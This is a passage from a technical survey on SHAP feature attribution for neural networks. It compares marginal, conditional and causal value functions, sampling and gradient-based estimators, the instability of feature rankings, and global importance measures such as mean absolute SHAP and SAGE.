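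Conditional SHAP still satisfies Shapley's axioms, which apply to $v$. The ignored input changes $v$ when it is added first, so it gets a nonzero value. But this violates a requirement on $f$ that Sundararajan and Najmi call Dummy, which says that an input that never affects the model's output should get zero. The fixed-baseline and marginal rules meet this requirement. An auditor who used conditional SHAP to check whether a lending model ignores applicants' ethnicity could wrongly conclude that it doesn't. Chen and colleagues suggest that the same behaviour might help detect when permitted inputs act as proxies for an excluded one, but they add that ordinary correlation analysis can also reveal this.

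### Dropping a feature as an intervention

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make a causal argument for the marginal rule. They separate a person's actual features from the numbers that someone feeds into the algorithm. Age and blood pressure are linked in the person, but typing a different age into the program does not change the entry for blood pressure. To explain why the program returned a certain output, an analyst needs to know what happens when some inputs are set to the person's values and the rest vary as they normally do. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where $do(\cdot)$ means setting a variable instead of observing it, this is

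$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})],$$

which is the marginal value function. The only causal fact the argument needs is that the inputs determine the output, and for a computer program that is certain. Janzing and colleagues conclude that Lundberg and Lee's approximation is conceptually right and their definition wrong. They warn against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation, and name Aas and colleagues as an example.

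In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) goes further and calls the conditional rule fundamentally flawed. He shows that, for two inputs, conditional SHAP values are the average of two causal explanations. In the example above, if $x_2$ caused $x_1$, revealing the cause first would give $x_2$ a value of $\rho x_2$ and $x_1$ the remaining $x_1-\rho x_2$. If $x_1$ caused $x_2$, $x_1$ would get a value of $x_1$ and $x_2$ would get 0. Averaging the two sets of values gives the conditional result. Rozenfeld infers that the rule treats correlation as causation in both directions.

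The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on reading a SHAP value as a causal effect. One can also read $v(S)$ as the best guess at the prediction from partial information. The credit for $x_2$ is then justified, because someone who knows only that $x_2=2$ should expect a prediction of 1.6. Janzing and colleagues show which rule describes how the program works, but not that everyone who asks for an explanation wants to know that.

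### Unrealistic inputs

Aas and colleagues note that features in real data are rarely independent, so the marginal rule may approximate the conditional one badly. In simulations with a linear model and three equally correlated features, every alternative they tried was more accurate than the marginal rule once the correlation exceeded 0.05. With ten skewed features and a non-linear model, the marginal rule's average error was 1.18, compared with 0.20 for their best method. They measured error against the exact conditional values, so the experiments show that marginal SHAP is a poor substitute for conditional SHAP, but not which of the two an analyst should want.

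Their real example shows how much the choice can matter. They explained a model that predicted mortgage default from 28 features, sorted into 12 groups. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk more than any other under their conditional method but lowered it more than any other under the marginal rule.

Another objection, from Jullum and colleagues, is that the marginal rule involves running the model on implausible combinations of features. Rozenfeld, who prefers the marginal rule, gives the example of overwriting ages, which can produce a licence holder who is too young to drive. This matters for neural networks because training constrains their outputs only where there are data, so two networks with the same accuracy can behave very differently elsewhere.

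Suppose two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. One network computes $x_1$ and another computes $11x_1-10x_2$, so they agree on every case that can occur. When both inputs are 1, the base value is 0.5, the prediction is 1, and the SHAP values are as follows.

| Model | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
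| $11x_1-10x_2$ | (5.5, −5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

*InstaSHAP* (2025) objects that marginal and baseline methods overemphasise a model's algebraic structure at the expense of the statistical structure. The second row is an example, because the large numbers cancel in every real case. A supporter of the marginal rule can answer that they still describe the network correctly. If a fault in the data feed left $x_2$ stuck at 0, an input of $x_1=1$ would produce an output of 11, and an engineer would want to know this in advance. But the values of 5.5 and −5 are mostly a distraction for someone trying to understand ordinary predictions.

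Marginal-type SHAP values depend partly on how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs, which dishonest developers can exploit. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes an attack by Slack and others, who built models that relied solely on a sensitive feature, such as race, for all realistic inputs. They changed the models' behaviour only on unrealistic inputs, and this was enough to make marginal-type SHAP values give that feature no credit.

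When inputs depend on each other as strongly as the two equal inputs in the example, an analyst has to choose between never querying unrealistic inputs and always giving an ignored input zero. The models $f=x_1$ and $f=x_2$ return the same output for every realistic case, so a method restricted to those cases must explain them identically. But the values have to add up to 0.5, so giving the ignored input zero requires (0.5, 0) for the first model and (0, 0.5) for the second.

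Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap, with the value function

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in Z],$$

where $Z$ is a region of realistic inputs. One way to compute it is to train a classifier that recognises realistic inputs, fill in the absent features as the marginal rule does, and discard the combinations that the classifier rejects. Taufiq and colleagues report that the results withstand changes to the model outside the data and depend less on the features' distribution than conditional SHAP does. The compromise does not escape the conflict. In the example with two equal inputs, the classifier would reject every mismatched pair, and ManifoldShap would give (0.25, 0.25) for $f=x_1$, as conditional SHAP does. With weaker dependence it rejects fewer combinations and stays closer to the marginal values. The results also depend on where the analyst draws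 the boundary of $Z$.

An earlier method by Yeh and others multiplies the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that unlikely inputs contribute little. Taufiq and colleagues object that this explains a different function from the model. For independent standard normal inputs and $f(x)=\exp(x_1^2/2)$, the density cancels the dependence on $x_1$, so the method assigns $x_1$ a value of zero even though the model depends only on $x_1$.

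### Causal Shapley values

Janzing and colleagues intervene on the program's inputs. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, intervene on the features in the world, so that changing one feature also changes whatever it causes. Their value function is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)],$$

the same expression as before, but the absent features now respond to the present ones wherever there is a causal link.

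The ignored input's causal value therefore depends on why the two inputs are correlated. Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature $x_1$ and ignores the season $x_2$. The season affects the temperature, so setting the season changes the expected prediction, and the causal values equal the conditional ones, $x_1-\rho x_2/2$ and $\rho x_2/2$. If instead the ignored input is an effect of the used one, or both share a common cause, setting it doesn't change the expected prediction, and its causal value is zero. Neither marginal nor conditional SHAP distinguishes these cases, because neither uses information about causes.

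Heskes and colleagues argue that people want such distinctions. A temperature of 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for autumn, but marginal SHAP gives the same explanation of the predicted rentals for a winter day and an autumn day at that temperature. They also split each Shapley value into a direct effect, through the model's use of the feature itself, and an indirect effect, through other features that it influences. In the rental example, the season's Shapley value is entirely indirect. The same split works for conditional SHAP, where it would at least show that the model never used the season. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) also uses a decomposition to combine marginal and conditional SHAP in one explanation.

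A causal rule for leaving features out requires someone to supply the causal structure, which correlations alone do not reveal. Heskes and colleagues accept a partial ordering of the features instead, but a wrong ordering will produce wrong values. The meaning of "interventional" also varies between papers. Chen and colleagues use it for the marginal rule, whereas *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for a rule that follows the causal structure of the data.

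Frye, Feige and Rowat's asymmetric Shapley values also include causal knowledge, by using only orders that put causes first. They credit the season with the full $\rho x_2$. Heskes and colleagues object that adding a causal link of zero strength can change the result. For example, suppose a network takes two independent coin flips, coded as 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. When the output is 1, each input has a SHAP value of 1/4. Just declaring that the first input precedes the second changes the values to 0 and 1/2.

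*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) applies asymmetric values, placing genes before the disease state they influence. It states that symmetric and asymmetric values are the same under the marginal rule. This is true for additive models but not for the coin-flip example. The flips are independent, so marginal and conditional values are equal, but the ordering still changes the values.

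### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues choose between the rules according to the application. They recommend the marginal rule ("true to the model") for the applicant the bank refused and the conditional rule ("true to the data") for the biologist in the cancer laboratory. They tested both recommendations.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression on data from a peer-to-peer lender to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set up to ten of them, one after another, to their average. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was almost inevitable, because the marginal SHAP value in a linear model is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, the coefficient times the distance from the mean, which is how much the score (the log odds of default) changes when that feature is set to its mean. The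 test also assumes that an applicant can change one input and leave the others alone. If paying off a debt also changes the number of open accounts, the applicant needs to know the causal effects in the world, which neither marginal nor conditional SHAP provides. Marginal SHAP is therefore better for explaining why the model refused an applicant than for advising the applicant what to do.

For the second, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP spread the credit back over the group and recovered more of the 40 true genes than marginal SHAP did. But it also credits correlated genes that have no effect on the response, so it is better suited to shortlisting genes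 for laboratory testing than to identifying causes. Marginal SHAP performed about as well as conditional SHAP when they replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a regression that shares weight among correlated inputs. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

The distinction is useful, but "true to the data" overstates what conditional SHAP values measure. The conditional value function combines the model with the dependence among its inputs and does not include the target $Y$. A network that always returns the same number gives every feature a conditional SHAP value of zero, however strongly the features relate to the target. Correlation with the target would detect those relations if they were linear. SHAP values that are "true to the model" do not imply a link to the target either, because a network may make good use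 of a suppressor, a feature that is unrelated to the target but cancels noise in another feature.

Switching rules also does not fix unstable rankings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) extends a theorem about collinear features (features that are nearly linear functions of each other) to conditional SHAP. When two such features have equal effects, no method can rank them in a way that is both stable and faithful to the model. The paper's experiments are weaker support than the theorem because they used the shap package's "interventional" mode, which the paper acknowledges is not a definitive test of conditional SHAP.

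For analysts who want conditional values, the main difficulty is still estimation. Recent work uses new tools, such as tabular foundation models (networks pretrained to make predictions on unfamiliar tables). But *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that neither shapr nor xplainfi, two packages that support the conditional rule, provides confidence intervals with established guarantees for the conditional importances it returns. A small conditional value for an input may therefore reflect a real dependence or an error in the estimated distribution, and the analyst cannot tell which from the software's output alone.

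## Computing SHAP values for a neural network

The marginal rule avoids estimating a conditional distribution, but exact SHAP values still require too many runs of the network. A model with $n$ features has $2^n$ coalitions, and the value of each coalition is an average over the background data. With 10 features and 100 background rows, one prediction takes 1,024 × 100 = 102,400 runs. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) computed exact values this way for 9,000 borrowers in a ten-feature loan dataset, which took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly 10,000 runs per second. At that speed, a single prediction with 20 features would take about three hours, and one with 30 features about four months. Miao and Matveev's image classifier has 3,072 colour values as features, so its number of coalitions has 925 digits.

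Efficient exact methods exist for some models with a known structure, such as linear models and decision trees. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) points out that, for models in general, even guaranteeing an estimate within a fixed percentage of the true value is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Analysts therefore estimate SHAP values, either from a sample of coalitions or from an approximation that uses the network's internals.

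### Permutation sampling

The simplest estimate follows directly from the definition of a SHAP value as an average over orders.

1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Start with every feature absent, so that the output is the base value.
3. Make the features present one at a time, in that order, and credit each with the change in $v$.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each feature's credits.

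One order gives an estimate for every feature and requires only $n-1$ new coalition values, because the empty and full coalitions are the same in every order. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling required more coalition values because it treated each feature separately. The credits in every order add up to the correct total, so the estimates do too, however few orders the analyst draws. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the individual estimates are accurate.

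For the four-input model $f(x)=x_1+x_2^2+x_3x_4$ at the point $(1,2,2,1)$, the prediction is 7, the base value is 1, and the exact SHAP values are 1, 3, 1 and 1. In every order of adding the features, $x_1$ contributes 1 and $x_2$ contributes 3, because neither interacts with another feature. But $x_3$ contributes 2 if it is added after $x_4$ and 0 if it is added before. With 100 random orders, the estimate for $x_3$ has a standard error of 0.1, and halving this error requires 400 orders.

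The analyst can remove this error by following each order with its reverse. Feature $x_3$ then gets 2 in one order and 0 in the other, so the average is exactly right after a single pair. The errors cancel in the same way for any interaction between two features, but not for interactions among three or more.

### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee introduced Kernel SHAP, which estimates all the SHAP values together by linear regression. Each data point in the regression is a coalition, written as a vector $z$ with a 1 for each feature that is present and a 0 for each that is absent.

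1. Draw a sample of coalitions.
2. Compute $v(z)$ for each one from the background data.
3. Fit $g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i z_i$ by weighted least squares, with $\phi_0$ fixed at the base value and the other coefficients forced to add up to the prediction minus $\phi_0$.
4. Read off the coefficients $\phi_i$ as the estimated SHAP values.

The weight of a coalition depends only on its size. With $M$ for the number of features and $|z|$ for the number present, it is

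$$\pi(z)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}.$$

For $M=4$, coalitions of one, two and three features have weights of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25. The formula gives the empty and full coalitions infinite weight, so step 3 makes the fit match them exactly.

With these weights, a regression over all the coalitions returns the exact SHAP values. The sickness score is small enough to check by hand. Fever alone and cough alone each score 5, and the two coefficients must add up to 2. Both single-symptom coalitions have the same weight, so the regression minimises $(5-\phi_1)^2+(5-\phi_2)^2$ subject to $\phi_1+\phi_2=2$. The solution is 1 for each symptom, as before. The fitted line describes the score badly, giving 1 instead of 5 for a patient with only a fever, but its coefficients still equal the SHAP values. Abraham Charnes and colleagues published an equivalent result in 1988, which Lundberg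 and Lee came across while preparing their paper.

The poor fit starts to matter when the analyst uses only a sample of coalitions. If $v$ is additive, so that each feature always adds the same amount, any sample large enough to determine the coefficients gives the exact answer. Otherwise the coefficients depend on which coalitions are in the sample. Musco and Witter prove an error bound that grows with the misfit of the best linear approximation, and in their experiments the error also grows with this misfit.

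Most implementations also draw each coalition together with its complement (all the features it leaves out). Musco and Witter found that this cut the squared error by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size they tried. The reason was unclear until Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) showed in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* that SHAP values depend only on the differences $v(S)-v(\bar S)$ between a coalition and its complement. For feature $i$, Shapley's formula adds the score of each coalition that contains $i$ and subtracts its complement's score with the same weight. In the sickness score, fever alone and cough alone are complements and score the same, so their scores cancel. If each symptom alone scored 100 instead of 5, both SHAP values would still be 1.

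With pairing, anything that cancels in this way has no effect on the regression. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves that paired Kernel SHAP gives the same estimates as a larger regression with a term for every two-feature interaction, so the analyst gets the benefit of those terms without fitting them.

### How many calls an accurate estimate takes

Researchers usually compare estimators by their error after a given number of calls, where one call means computing $v$ for one coalition. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee compared Kernel SHAP with Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling and with LIME on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its inputs and one that used 3 of 100. They estimated the value assigned to one feature 200 times at each number of calls. Kernel SHAP was more accurate than the older sampling method for the same number of calls, particularly when they added a penalty that favours small coefficients.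 LIME's values could differ substantially from the SHAP values.

That comparison is now mostly of historical interest, because it covered one feature of one case in each tree and no neural networks. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) reports a broader test on eight datasets, with 40 calls per feature. It measured relative squared error, the squared distance between the estimated and true SHAP values divided by the squared length of the vector of true values. The error averaged 0.0009 for Kernel SHAP and 0.0015 for permutation sampling. On breast cancer data, permutation sampling had the lower error, 0.0011 compared with 0.0023 for Kernel SHAP, so the advantage reported in 2017 holds on average but not on every dataset.

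Later estimators improve on Kernel SHAP in two ways. One is to choose coalitions better. With 100 features, Kernel SHAP is about 25 times as likely to draw a coalition of one feature as a coalition of 50. Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP draws every size equally often, which matches the equal total weight of each size in Shapley's formula. They tested it on tree models, whose exact SHAP values are quick to compute, using ten model calls per feature. On data about American communities and their crime rates, the relative squared error was 0.118 for basic Kernel SHAP, 0.023 for the optimised version in the shap package and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. Leverage SHAP's error vector was therefore still about 12% as long as the vector of true values.

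Musco and Witter also prove that on the order of $n\log n$ calls are enough for a regression fit close to the best possible. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that the more complicated parts of the error become negligible beyond $n\log^4 n$ calls for Kernel SHAP and $n\log^2 n$ for Leverage SHAP. These counts are sufficient but may not be necessary, so Kernel SHAP may not need more calls than Leverage SHAP.

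The other improvement replaces the linear model of $v$ with a more flexible one. Witter and colleagues' Regression MSR fits decision trees to the sampled coalitions, computes the trees' exact Shapley values and then corrects them using the trees' errors. OddSHAP, from Fumagalli and colleagues, uses trees only to find the strongest interactions and adds these to the regression. It leaves out interactions among an even number of features because they cancel under paired sampling when written in a suitable form.

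Six of the tests in these two papers used a neural network with few enough inputs to calculate SHAP values exactly. The table gives squared errors in units of 0.00001.

| Network and number of calls | Permutation sampling | Kernel SHAP | Leverage SHAP | Regression MSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census data, 40 per feature | 426 | 157 | 54 | 1.7 | – |
| Forest fires, 40 per feature | 23 | 7.0 | 7.9 | 2.9 | – |
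| Real estate, 40 per feature | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.002 | – |
| Bicycle rentals, 40 per feature | 587 | 281 | 191 | 62 | – |
| Film reviews, 1,440 | 62 | – | 7.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Images, 1,705 | 12 | – | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The first four rows show relative errors from Witter and colleagues, and the others show absolute errors from Fumagalli and colleagues, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The film-review network's features were 14 words or word parts, and the image network's were 16 patches. Regression MSR's error was less than half of Leverage SHAP's in five of the six tests. The exception was the real-estate data, where all four methods were almost exact. OddSHAP did better than Regression MSR mainly on tree models with 30 or more features. Regression MSR can be worse than Kernel SHAP when there are too few calls to train its trees.

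Results from tree models do not always carry over to neural networks. Fumagalli and colleagues also tested a method that assumes there are no interactions among five or more features. It was more accurate than OddSHAP on several tree models, but its error on the film-review network was about 35 times OddSHAP's. They found that interactions among that many features were negligible in the trees but active in the networks.

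All these methods choose coalitions without using the values already computed. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) describes an estimator that uses those values to choose the next pair of coalitions, picking the pair expected to most reduce the uncertainty in the SHAP values. It had the lowest average error at every limit from 256 to 8,192 calls, and matched OddSHAP's accuracy with as few as half the calls. Choosing the coalitions takes time, though. When a call took 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG was the most accurate method for the same total time, but at 0.01 seconds OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner. A call with 100 background rows takes 0.01 seconds if the network runs 10,000 times per second, so for a small network on tabular data, making more calls is likely to be a better use of time than choosing coalitions this way.

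### Deep SHAP and expected gradients

The estimators above need only the network's outputs, so an auditor who can query a model but not inspect its internals can use them. Someone with access to the internals can avoid most of the runs by using Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP. It adapts DeepLIFT, which compares the explained case with a reference input.

1. Run the network on the explained case and on the reference input, and record the value of every unit.
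2. Split the network into simple components, such as a weighted sum or an activation function. For each input of a component, divide its SHAP value within that component by its difference from the reference. The result is a multiplier.
3. Work backwards from the output, multiplying the multipliers along each path and adding up the paths.
4. Multiply each feature's total multiplier by the feature's difference from the reference.

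For a feature $x_i$ with reference value $x_i'$, hidden units $h_j$ and output $f$, steps 3 and 4 are

$$m_{x_i\to f}=\sum_j m_{x_i\to h_j}\,m_{h_j\to f},\qquad \phi_i\approx m_{x_i\to f}\,(x_i-x_i').$$

The first equation has the same form as the chain rule for derivatives, so one backward pass gives the values for all the features. Lundberg and Lee use the average input as the reference. The shap package instead uses each background row in turn and averages the results. With 100 rows, this takes about 100 backward passes, whether the network has 10 input features or 1,000.

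Deep SHAP is approximate because it treats each component of the network as linear between the reference and the explained case. For example, a network might consist of the single unit $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-2)$, with the reference $(0,0)$ and the case $(2,1)$. The sum inside the unit rises by 3, from −2 to 1, and the output rises from 0 to 1, so the activation function has a multiplier of 1/3. Deep SHAP therefore gives $x_1$ a value of 2/3 and $x_2$ a value of 1/3. The exact SHAP values are 1/2 each, because neither feature can raise the output above zero without the other. Both pairs of values add up to 1, but more computation would not bring Deep SHAP's values closer to the exact ones.

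Expected gradients needs derivatives of the output but no special rules for the network's components. The program draws a background row $x'$ and a random fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and computes the derivatives at the point that lies that fraction of the way from $x'$ to the explained case $x$. The attribution of feature $i$ is the average of many such draws:

$$\phi_i\approx\mathbb{E}_{x',\alpha}\!\left[(x_i-x_i')\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\right].$$

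In the one-unit example, the output is flat for the first two-thirds of the way from $(0,0)$ to $(2,1)$, and after that both derivatives are 1. The average derivative is therefore 1/3 for each input, and the attributions are again 2/3 and 1/3. The difference from 1/2 would remain even with exact computation, because expected gradients estimates the Aumann–Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value for players who can take part to any degree instead of being either present or absent. The two versions agree for additive models and for a plain product such as $x_3x_4$, but not in general.

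For a network with 20 features and 100 background rows, the requirements for explaining one prediction compare as follows.

| Method | Access to the network | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All coalitions | Queries | About 105 million runs |
| Permutation sampling | Queries | 1,900 runs per order |
| Kernel SHAP and its successors | Queries | 100 runs per coalition |
| Deep SHAP | Every unit | About 100 backward passes |
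| Expected gradients | Derivatives | One backward pass per draw |

When there are many predictions to explain, another option is to train a second model that outputs the SHAP values directly. *InstaSHAP* describes an earlier method of this kind, FastSHAP, which trains a network to minimise Kernel SHAP's regression error over the whole dataset. InstaSHAP itself trains an additive model, a sum of functions of one feature each, so that its parts are the model's conditional SHAP values. Once trained, either one explains a new case in a single pass. However, the training takes time, and the second model may not have learned the SHAP values accurately. Running it again on the same case doesn't reveal this error, because the output is the same each time.

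### Explanation multiplicity

Because of sampling, two analysts can get different SHAP values for the same prediction of the same network. Hwang and colleagues call this "explanation multiplicity". They measured it on four tabular datasets, which covered credit risk (988 people), diabetes (392), income (45,960) and loan defaults (45,000). Their models included two kinds of neural network and three kinds of tree model. They used Kernel SHAP with 100 background rows, as is common in the shap package's tutorials.

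To separate the sources of variation, they used two random seeds. In one set of five runs, they kept the trained model and changed the seed that selects the background rows. In the other, they kept the explainer's settings and retrained the model with different seeds. For each person, they compared the ten pairs of explanations from each set by the distance between the SHAP values and by the order of the features.

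The explanations looked stable when measured by distance. In the main results, the share of pairs that differed by more than a benchmark for random variation rounded to zero. The feature rankings were much less stable. For the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tabular data, the top three features differed in 28% of pairs on the credit data, 30% on diabetes, 24% on income and 49% on loan defaults, even though the model had not changed.

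Often the difference was only a swap between third and fourth place, but on the loan-default data it reached the top of the list.

| Dataset | Pairs with different leading features | People whose leading feature changed in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Loan defaults | 42.9% | 67.7% |

The calculation covered all 1,024 coalitions of the ten features in the loan-default data, so these changes must come from the choice of background rows. Each sample of rows defines a slightly different value function, with its own exact SHAP values.

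Small errors can change a ranking, as the four-input model shows. At the point $(1,2,2,1)$, the exact SHAP values of $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are all 1. With 100 random background rows, even a calculation over all 16 coalitions has a standard error of 0.10 for $x_1$ and 0.12 for $x_3$ and $x_4$. These errors are small relative to the values, but because the exact values are tied, chance alone decides which of the three features ranks second. Hwang and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in the loan-default data, where only 6.7% of borrowers default and many SHAP values are small and close together. They do not establish that this causes the unstable rankings. On these data, confident predictions sometimes had less stable rankings than uncertain ones.

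Retraining generally changed the explanations more than new background rows did on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones, though some models were exceptions. A network trained on a few hundred people depends heavily on its random starting point, so it makes sense that its explanations do too.

Using more background rows makes the top-ranked features more consistent. On the loan-default data, the share of pairs with different top-three features fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. On the diabetes data, it fell to almost zero when Hwang and colleagues used all the training rows. On the credit data, about 9% to 13% of pairs still exceeded the benchmark with all the training rows, for most ways of choosing the background sample. Those data have 16 features, and the calculation used at most 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions, so sampling error remained.

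Replacing the training data with a few K-means cluster centres made repeated runs agree much more closely, but on values that differed from those computed with the full training data. On the loan-default data, the SHAP values were roughly three to eight times as far from the full-data values as those computed with 100 random rows. For a decision tree, the top-three features differed from the full-data result by more than the benchmark in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random rows. A trustworthy ranking therefore needs more than stability across runs.

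### Checking that a ranking is stable

The basic check is to repeat the whole calculation with new background rows and coalitions and report how much each feature's SHAP value changes. Hwang and colleagues give an example for a credit applicant whom the network rated a bad risk with probability 0.94.

| Feature | Median SHAP value | Range over five runs | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
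| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 |

No feature ranked in the top three in four or more of the five runs, so the three main reasons given in a refusal letter to this applicant would depend on the seed. This applicant is an extreme case, since the median applicant in the same data had three such features. Five runs are enough to reveal a problem this large, but too few to measure small differences in stability.

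If the ranking changes, the analyst can keep the background rows fixed and redraw the coalitions to measure the error from sampling coalitions, which more calls to the network or a better estimator will reduce. The shapr package of Jullum and colleagues reports this error as a standard deviation for each SHAP value, and *SIM-Shapley* (2025) describes an algorithm that tracks the variance of its estimates and stops when they have converged. Neither measure covers the choice of background rows, so the ranking can be unstable even when the standard deviation is small. To test the background, the analyst can keep the coalitions fixed and double the number of rows until the ranking stops changing. With a dozen features or fewer, the analyst can also use every coalition for a handful of cases and compare the results with the estimates.

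Two features whose estimated SHAP values are close are best compared by the difference between their values in each run. If the sign of that difference changes from run to run, the features should be reported as tied. More computation will separate two features whose exact values differ, but not $x_1$ and $x_3$ in the example above, whose exact values are equal.

A researcher who uses the network to learn about the target should also retrain it several times and repeat the SHAP calculation for each version, because a ranking that changes with the training seed describes one network and not the data. A bank explaining a refusal doesn't need to retrain, because it uses only one model. The same applies to correlations with the network's predictions, but not to correlations with the target, which don't involve the network.

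## From single predictions to a ranking of inputs

A SHAP value describes one feature in one prediction. To rank a network's inputs, an analyst needs one number per feature for the whole dataset. Several methods produce such a number, and they can rank the same inputs differently.

### Mean absolute SHAP

The usual method is to compute SHAP values for every row of a dataset, drop the signs and take the average. For feature $i$ and $N$ rows,

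$$I_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\bigl|\phi_i(x^{(j)})\bigr|.$$

Mean absolute SHAP has the same units as the prediction. If a network outputs probabilities, a value of 0.05 means that the feature's typical contribution is five percentage points, up or down. We average absolute values because SHAP values measure departures from the average prediction, and the signed values cancel over the whole dataset. In the four-input model $f(x)=x_1+x_2^2+x_3x_4$, the SHAP values are $x_1$, $x_2^2-1$, $x_3x_4/2$ and $x_3x_4/2$, and each averages zero.

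Analysts usually show the result as a sorted bar chart, with the largest value at the top. A bar can't show whether an input has a small effect on many cases or a large effect on a few. Suppose an additive model has two yes-or-no inputs. One applies to 1% of people and raises the output by 10. The other applies to half of them and raises it by 0.4. The rare input has a SHAP value of 9.9 for the people it applies to and −0.1 for everyone else, so its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.198. The common input has a SHAP value of 0.2 or −0.2 for everyone, so its mean is 0.2. The two bars are almost the same length, even though the rare input has a far larger effect on the few people it applies to than the common input has on anyone.

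The shap package's other summary plot, the beeswarm, avoids this problem by showing every case. Each feature has a row of dots, one per case, placed by SHAP value and coloured by the feature's own value. *Designing Explainable Predictive Machine Learning Artifacts* (2023) describes both plots as tools for a global view of a model. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, drew a beeswarm for a tree model of mortality among 14,407 Americans. Many medical test results had a long tail of dots on the side of higher risk, so a test with a short bar could still matter enormously for a particular person. No result lowered the predicted risk by nearly as much as an abnormal result could raise it.

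A dependence plot shows one feature in more detail, with its value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) proposes it as an alternative to the partial dependence plot, which shows only the average output at each value of the feature, as a single line. A dependence plot can show different SHAP values for cases with the same feature value. In the mortality model, for example, a systolic blood pressure of 180 added more risk for younger people than for older ones.

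For the four-input model, the dependence plot of $x_1$ is a straight line and that of $x_2$ is a parabola. In the plot of $x_3$, the dots fan out. They all lie at zero when $x_3=0$, but when $x_3=2$ the SHAP value equals $x_4$, so they spread out with a standard deviation of 1. Colouring the dots by $x_4$ shows that the spread comes from $x_4$.

Vertical spread is a reliable sign of interaction only if the inputs are independent or the SHAP values are marginal. Under the conditional rule, correlation alone can produce the spread. For example, if the model is $f(x)=x_1$ and the unused input $x_2$ is correlated with $x_1$, the conditional SHAP value of $x_1$ also depends on $x_2$, although the model has no interactions.

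### Moving the prediction and improving it

Mean absolute SHAP does not involve the target, so a feature ranks high if it moves the predictions, even in the wrong direction. Suppose the target is $Y=x_1$, but a badly trained network computes $f(x)=x_1+x_2$, where the inputs are independent and standard normal. The SHAP values are $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the two features tie.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, propose a measure called SAGE that tells the two apart. It applies Shapley's formula to the model's error, with the value function

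$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing,Y)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\bigr].$$

Here $\ell$ is a loss such as the squared error, $f_S(X_S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, and $f_\varnothing$ is the average prediction. The value of a coalition is how much knowing its features reduces the expected loss. The values for the badly trained network are as follows.

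| Features known | Prediction | Mean squared error | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | $x_2$ | 2 | −1 |
| Both | $x_1+x_2$ | 1 | 0 |

In either order, $x_1$ adds 1 and $x_2$ subtracts 1, so their SAGE values are 1 and −1. They sum to zero because this network is no more accurate than a constant prediction.

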